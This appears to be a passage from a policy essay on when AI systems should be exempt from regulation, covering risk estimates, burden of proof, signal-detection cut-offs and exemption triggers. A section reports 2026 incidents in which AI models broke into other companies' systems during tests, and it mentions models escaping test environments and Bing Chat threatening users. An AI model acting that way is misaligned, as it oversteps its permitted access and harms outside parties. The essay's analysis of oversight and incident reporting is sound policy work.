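Forecasters with good records on other subjects are much less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster," chosen for past accuracy, gave 0.38 percent. These forecasts predate the rapid progress of the past four years, and nobody has a record of accuracy on questions that take 80 years to settle. A skeptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, argues that forecasts beyond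 about five years are nearly useless for policy. It proposes starting any estimate from the historical rate of human extinction, which is zero. But anyone alive to calculate that rate would find it to be zero, so it is weak evidence about a new technology.

These estimates differ by a factor of about 26, from 0.38 percent to 10 percent, and individual answers vary far more. Even the lowest estimate is far above the mugger's one in a trillion. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, a risk of 0.38 percent is about one in 20,000 a year. The $2 billion frontier rule from the earlier breakeven example would justify its cost by removing about 1 percent of that risk, so someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure can't dismiss the rule as a mugging.

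Broughel could fairly answer that what matters is how much a particular rule lowers the risk, not the total risk. The reduction might be only one part in 1,000, or one in 20 million a year, and a claim that small is easy to make and impossible to check. But a tiny probability isn't suspicious in itself. A seat belt has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving the driver's life on a short trip, yet nobody compares the people who recommend it to muggers, because crash tests and accident records show what belts do. Broughel is therefore right to demand evidence that an AI rule would work. His demand for evidence that the problem exists is reasonable only if he accepts evidence short of the catastrophe itself, such as a test showing that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

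### When a cut-off begs the question

A de minimis cut-off seems to avoid these problems, because a regulator can ignore the mugger, the strange matter and the far end of the tail if their probabilities are low enough. It works well for some systems, such as the bookkeeping assistant. Its 2,000 customers can each lose $5,000, so the total loss would be $10 million even if all of them received a penalty at once. Because the firm can count the assistant's errors and the loss has a limit, exempting the assistant doesn't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence.

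A cut-off is also a fair response to a threat when the only reason to take it seriously is its claimed size. The mugger doesn't explain how he would deliver the reward, and he could have named any figure. If someone claimed that bookkeeping software might end civilization but couldn't describe how, an agency could ignore the claim without estimating its probability.

A de minimis cut-off is harder to apply to the public frontier model. Suppose the regulator ignores any yearly risk below one in 100,000. Estimates for the model range from one in 10,000 to one in a million, so the regulator must first decide which side of the cut-off the model is on, which was the original disagreement. A developer who says the model is exempt because its risk is trivial has assumed the low estimate, and a critic who says it obviously exceeds the cut-off has assumed the high one. Under pure uncertainty, the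 regulator can't apply the cut-off at all, because there is no probability to compare with it.

When losses are fat-tailed, a probability cut-off also caps the size of the losses counted. In the example with a one-in-100 chance of a billion-dollar disaster, a regulator who ignores the part of the tail with a combined chance below one in 10,000 ignores every loss above $10 trillion. The expected loss is then about $1 billion a year. Moving the cut-off to one in 100,000 raises the expected loss to about $10 billion. The cut-off makes the answer finite by leaving out the disasters in dispute, and the choice between these two cut-offs decides whether a demanding rule passes.

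A capability threshold avoids part of this difficulty. If a test shows that a model gives an attacker no useful help with a pathogen, the regulator can exempt the model from biological safeguards without estimating the probability of an attack. If the test shows that the model does help, the regulator still doesn't know that probability, but it can no longer call the risk trivial just because nobody has measured it.

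## Who must prove the risk, and when an exemption should end

Suppose nobody has tested the internal model for its ability to break into other companies' systems. The regulator has no evidence that the model is dangerous, and the developer has none that it is safe. The law still needs a default, a rule that determines whether employees may keep using the model until someone produces evidence. Exempting the model by default exposes outsiders to an untested risk, while covering it by default burdens the developer and the people the model might have helped, even if it is safe.

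### Three defaults

A permissive default exempts a model until a regulator shows that it is risky. Adam Thierer popularized a version of this as "permissionless innovation," under which governments allow new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. OSHA carried a similar burden in the Benzene case, but its inspectors could measure the air in a factory. An AI regulator usually can't examine a model unless the developer gives it access. A developer that benefits from a lack of evidence also has little reason to look for any.

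Under a precautionary default, regulation covers a model until its developer shows that it is safe. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025), a Lancaster University working paper, distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of this idea. The Rio Declaration doesn't mention who bears the burden of proof. A 1998 statement by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists put the burden on whoever proposes the activity. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a Senate committee that a risky activity should wait until science shows that the damage *will not* occur, which is a higher standard of proof than criminal courts use.

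No language model could meet that last standard. If testers send a model three million requests and get no dangerous answer, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one answer in a million is dangerous. At a billion requests a day, that rate still allows up to 1,000 dangerous answers.

The other possibility is a conditional exemption, which lets the developer proceed without proving that its model is safe, as long as it registers the model, runs certain tests and reports what goes wrong. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides. A conditional exemption puts the first burden on the developer, which has the evidence, and leaves the regulator to make the case for anything stricter.

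### Two mistakes and their costs

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, which engineers developed for problems such as telling an aircraft from noise on a radar screen. A regulator also sees an imperfect signal, such as a test score, and may mistakenly regulate a harmless product or exempt a harmful one. The theory shows how much evidence the regulator should demand, given how bad each mistake would be.

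Suppose, with invented figures, that harmless models score 40 on average on a test of dangerous abilities and dangerous models score 60. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the groups overlap. The regulator will require safeguards for any model that scores above a cut-off. To find the best cut-off, it calculates

*R* = (chance that the model is harmless ÷ chance that it is dangerous) × (cost of wrongly regulating ÷ cost of wrongly exempting).

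For this test, Kaivanto's formula then reduces to

cut-off = 50 + 5 × ln(*R*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *R* is 1, the cut-off is 50, halfway between the two averages. It falls when wrongly exempting a model costs more, and rises when the model is more likely to be harmless.

In the earlier example, safeguards costing $20 million a year saved $50 million on average by halving the chance of a trillion-dollar attack. By those figures, wrongly regulating a harmless model costs $20 million, and wrongly exempting a dangerous one gives up a net benefit of $30 million.

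| What the regulator believes before the test | *R* | Best cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is as likely to be dangerous as harmless | 0.67 | 48 | Wait for the test result |
| The same, but an attack would do $1,000 trillion of damage | 0.0004 | 11 | Require safeguards now |
| The model has one chance in a million of being dangerous | 667,000 | 117 | Exempt it without a test |

With a cut-off of 11, about 99.8 percent of harmless models would score high enough to need safeguards, so waiting for the score is pointless. With a cut-off of 117, practically no dangerous model would score high enough, so there is no reason to run the test. Kaivanto compares the first case to a red light and the second to a green light. An amber light covers the cases in between, where the regulator should wait and monitor because the evidence could change its decision. Even with the best amber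 cut-off, 48, the regulator burdens 21 percent of harmless models and misses 11 percent of dangerous ones.

If the test were worthless, the amber light would disappear, and the regulator should require safeguards whenever *R* is below 1 and exempt the model whenever it is above 1. In the trillion-dollar case, this means requiring safeguards if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 40 percent. An official who put that chance at 45 percent and another who put it at 35 percent would reach opposite decisions, and neither could show the other to be wrong. Kaivanto expects this kind of polarization wherever people stop trusting the science of a risk. Better tests are therefore valuable even to people who otherwise disagree.

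Because *R* always combines the probability with the costs, the theory also supports the earlier criticism of cut-offs based on probability alone.

Kaivanto admits that interest groups will fight over every number in the formula. A deeper problem is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so nobody can add up the costs of wrongly regulating or exempting it. Kaivanto concludes that the approach doesn't fit such models. That seems right for deciding whether to regulate frontier AI as a whole. For a narrower decision, such as whether to require a particular cyber safeguard, rough cost estimates may be enough to show which light applies.

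### The value of waiting

In comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organization, argues for waiting to write new rules for AI. It recommends "strategic forbearance," which means enforcing existing laws on matters such as fraud, discrimination and product safety while agencies gather evidence. ICLE argues that a regulator that acts early may ban good uses and miss the real harms, and that its rules can outlive the conditions that produced them. Waiting preserves what economists call option value, the value of being able to write a better rule later.

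In the invented test, for example, suppose that a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If the regulator imposes safeguards on every model without testing, the expected net benefit is $5 million a year per model. If it waits for scores and uses the cut-off of 48, the expected net benefit rises to about $11 million, so the information is worth roughly $6 million a year per model.

But that argument favors waiting only if the regulator can't act now and relax the rule later. A regulator that required safeguards today and lifted them from low-scoring models next year would gain the $5 million in the meantime and lose nothing afterward. Kaivanto accordingly counts lost option value as a cost of wrongly *permitting* a harmful activity. The idea comes from a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on developing wilderness. A government that preserves a valley can still build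 on it later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building.

Option value therefore favors whichever choice is easier to reverse. An agency can repeal a reporting duty, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The effects of a ban on training large models are harder to undo than those of a reporting duty, because researchers may leave and rivals may move ahead. ICLE's argument is strong against bans and detailed design rules but weak against reporting duties.

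ICLE's main precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to license launches and protect people on the ground, but Congress barred it from regulating the safety of the people on board until enough flights had taken place to learn from. The FAA could act sooner after a serious incident. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. ICLE credits the policy with helping to create a thriving industry.

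The precedent is less helpful for frontier AI than ICLE suggests, because the people who faced the unregulated risk had agreed to it, whereas customers of a water plant hit by a cyberattack would not have. The deadline has also proved easy to move. The bar on regulation was due to end in 2012, but in 2015, a year after a test flight killed a pilot, Congress extended it to 2023. It now runs until 2028.

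### Evidence that only regulation would produce

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence of risk can prevent that evidence from appearing, because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published an explanation of what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because a plaintiff could use the documents in court. If developers are exempt until someone shows a risk, a developer that follows this advice also keeps its exemption.

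A clean record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades asking for more proof. That history is a reason to distrust such requests from industry, though it doesn't show that any particular request is wrong.

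Their most useful distinction is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include registering frontier models, including those used only inside the company, reporting serious incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

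Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistakenly making a company register "practically negligible." This is fair for registration, since Commerce's abandoned reporting rule would have cost each company roughly $33,500 a year at a lawyer's wage. But the measures they list also include risk assessments by independent outsiders, which could cost a start-up far more. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures, but this doesn't reduce the burden on a smaller company that has promised nothing. An exemption could reasonably spare small developers the outside assessments while still requiring them to register and report.

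ICLE disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it seems to. The space law that ICLE admires was a conditional exemption, because it relied on licenses and disclosure to produce knowledge during the waiting period. A similar arrangement for AI would postpone design rules but start reporting immediately.

### Building capacity first

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend generously on preparing to write good ones. According to the institute's announcement (LawAI, 2026), the essay assumes that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, that it might do so within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. It also assumes that governments will have to oversee these systems in some way and need years to build the institutions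 for it. Bullock (2026) contrasts this approach with both permissionless innovation and a requirement that developers prove safety before they proceed.

The argument depends most on the last assumption. An agency can't hire scarce experts or set up secure channels for sensitive information in the week after a disaster. Winter and Bullock therefore want reporting duties, whistleblower protections and government testing in place early, with audits to follow. They would also let agencies update the definition of a frontier model, and suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs. They expect a well-informed government to react less harshly in an emergency, which should appeal to companies.

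They would spend almost without limit on this preparation. They argue that a measure is worthwhile even if it has only a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history and otherwise achieves nothing. That is too generous, because the size of the improvement also matters and experts hired by one program are unavailable to another. They also understate the burden of reporting under the Commerce rule, which they describe as about five companies each sending an email every few months. The department expected far more work than that.

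The proposal is sound despite these faults of emphasis, but it leaves open which default should apply during the years it takes to build capacity. Someone also has to specify the "if" in an if-then rule, and older exemptions show how regulators have done so.

### Exemptions that can end

Federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects. To save time, an agency can create a categorical exclusion for a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as repairing a trail. The agency justifies the exclusion by citing its experience with similar projects. Officials are still supposed to check for extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered species beside the trail, that would make an ordinary project harmful and require a fuller review. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations on these reviews,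 so this check now depends on each agency's own procedures.

In 2009 the Interior Department used a categorical exclusion to approve BP's exploration plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The exclusion dated from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was common. Officials applied it even though Interior's list of extraordinary circumstances included highly uncertain effects and unknown risks. A year later the well blew out, killing 11 workers and spilling oil for 87 days. Interior restricted such exclusions for offshore drilling only after the disaster.

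The agency had based its exemption on old experience with a technology that had since changed, and it relied on a busy official to notice the exception. An AI exemption based on the good record of last year's models would have the same weakness.

The FDA has a tighter exemption for chemicals in food packaging. A 1995 rule, which draws on Judge Leventhal's reasoning in *Monsanto*, lets a company ask the agency to exempt a substance from the usual approval process. The company must normally show that the substance will make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet, or 1.5 micrograms a day. Known carcinogens don't qualify. The FDA set the limit low enough that, even if an exempt substance later turned out to cause cancer, the lifetime risk would probably be below one in a million.

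If significant new information casts doubt on the substance's safety or on how much of it people are exposed to, the FDA can reconsider the exemption without having to prove harm. It tells the company that the evidence may no longer support the exemption, and the company must then explain why the exemption should continue.

| Exemption | What supports it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The agency's experience with similar projects | Extraordinary circumstances, if an official notices them |
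| FDA packaging exemption | Data on exposure and toxicity from the company | New information that the company can't answer |
| Bar on passenger-safety rules for spaceflight | Too few flights to learn from, and passengers' consent | A date set by Congress; a serious incident permits narrower rules sooner |

The FDA's version is the best model for AI regulation. It is based on evidence about the particular product, and the company has a duty to respond when that evidence changes. It depends on the agency learning of the change, so an AI version would need a duty to report.

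### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 show the weakness of regulating AI when a company deploys it and leaving research alone, as lawmakers often propose. Exempting research seems sensible because a model in a laboratory has no customers to harm.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July was the first of several. Anthropic then reported that some Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (CNA, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had done the same to three other companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* mentions one count of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading developers. That count means little unless "incident" is defined, but the confirmed break-ins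 alone involve three of the largest developers.

All of the confirmed break-ins happened while companies were testing their models. An exemption for undeployed models would have excused OpenAI from any duty over the Hugging Face breach, because it had not released the model. Some of the models in the other tests may already have been on the market, but a law that regulated only their use by customers would not have covered those break-ins either. Even a definition of deployment that includes internal use might not cover testing, because a developer could argue that testing a model isn't using it.

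The exemption for testing is based on the assumption that a test stays inside the laboratory. Kaivanto relies on a similar assumption to explain regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a product under supervision for a limited time and on a small scale. A small trial limits the harm from a wrong decision, so the regulator can wait and monitor. But if the model can reach the internet, the size of the trial no longer limits the harm.

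Current law covers such events unevenly. CNA reports that no general American rule requires a company to disclose alarming behavior it finds in testing. Public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and states require notice when personal data leaks. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer might not have to report a break-in that injured nobody under that law unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

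What the EU AI Act covers is less clear than its text first suggests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may reach models they never release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act but thinks that future incidents may not be. If the reporting duty depends on the particulars of each incident, it is a poor basis for an early-warning system.

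Toh (2026) concludes in a Brennan Center brief, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The incidents support that conclusion for models that can act on computer systems, but they don't justify regulating every laboratory experiment. A university group testing a small model on a computer with no network connection poses none of this danger, and a law could exempt such work based on the model's abilities and its access to outside systems.

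### What should end an exemption

#### Incidents

An incident is the easiest trigger to defend in court because something has already happened. A small developer pays nothing until an incident occurs. If reporting a serious failure took the bookkeeping firm ten hours, the report would cost about $1,000 at a lawyer's wage.

The first incident could be a catastrophe, so the trigger for ending an exemption has to include near misses, such as a model getting out of its test environment without doing damage. But this trigger also gives companies a reason to hide incidents. American aviation regulators reduce that incentive by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI law could similarly let a developer keep its exemption while it investigates an incident it has reported, and withdraw the exemption immediately if the developer conceals one.

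The regulator must also decide whose exemption ends. If one company misconfigured a test, the others may have done nothing wrong. But if three developers report similar break-ins within a few months, the problem is probably how the industry tests its models, and the regulator should reconsider the exemption for every developer.

#### Capability results

A test result can end an exemption before anyone is hurt, so it is the best trigger when the possible harms are severe. It works for unreleased models and for small ones that fall below a computation threshold. The developer should have to repeat the test after any major change, including new tools or access to outside systems, since the old result may no longer reflect what the model can do.

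Testing is also the trigger most likely to burden small developers. At the invented prices used earlier, a screening questionnaire costs $1,000 and a full review costs $200,000. A start-up could afford the questionnaire, but a full review might use up much of its budget, even if the review found the model harmless. The government could remove most of that problem by paying for full reviews of 100 flagged models a year, which would cost $20 million.

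The bookkeeping firm should need neither. It builds on a model another company trained and can rely on that company's results unless it changes the model substantially. If 10,000 such firms each completed the questionnaire, they would spend $10 million on information the model's developer already had.

#### Scale of use

Scale is the easiest trigger to apply because a company can readily count its customers. It suits harms that are small for each person but add up across millions of people, such as tax errors. It is nearly useless for a model used only inside the company, which has no customers. A regulator could count the computation used to run such a model, but even a single agent with the wrong access can do a great deal of damage.

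Ending an exemption at a set size can also discourage growth. If gaining its millionth customer would subject a firm to duties costing $200,000 to meet, the firm has a reason to stop at 999,999. The law could give the firm a year's notice and introduce the duties in stages.

#### An expiry date

Some dangers will set off none of these triggers, so an exemption should also expire unless the regulator renews it. ICLE recommends expiry dates and regular reviews for AI *rules* because the technology changes quickly, and that reason applies equally to exemptions. An expiry date makes an official look at the evidence again and defend the exemption, instead of waiting for someone else to challenge it. The regulator could automatically renew exemptions for small developers whose registration is up to date, whose models have not changed much and who have had no serious incident. This would spare those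 developers uncertainty and let the regulator spend its time on the other exemptions.
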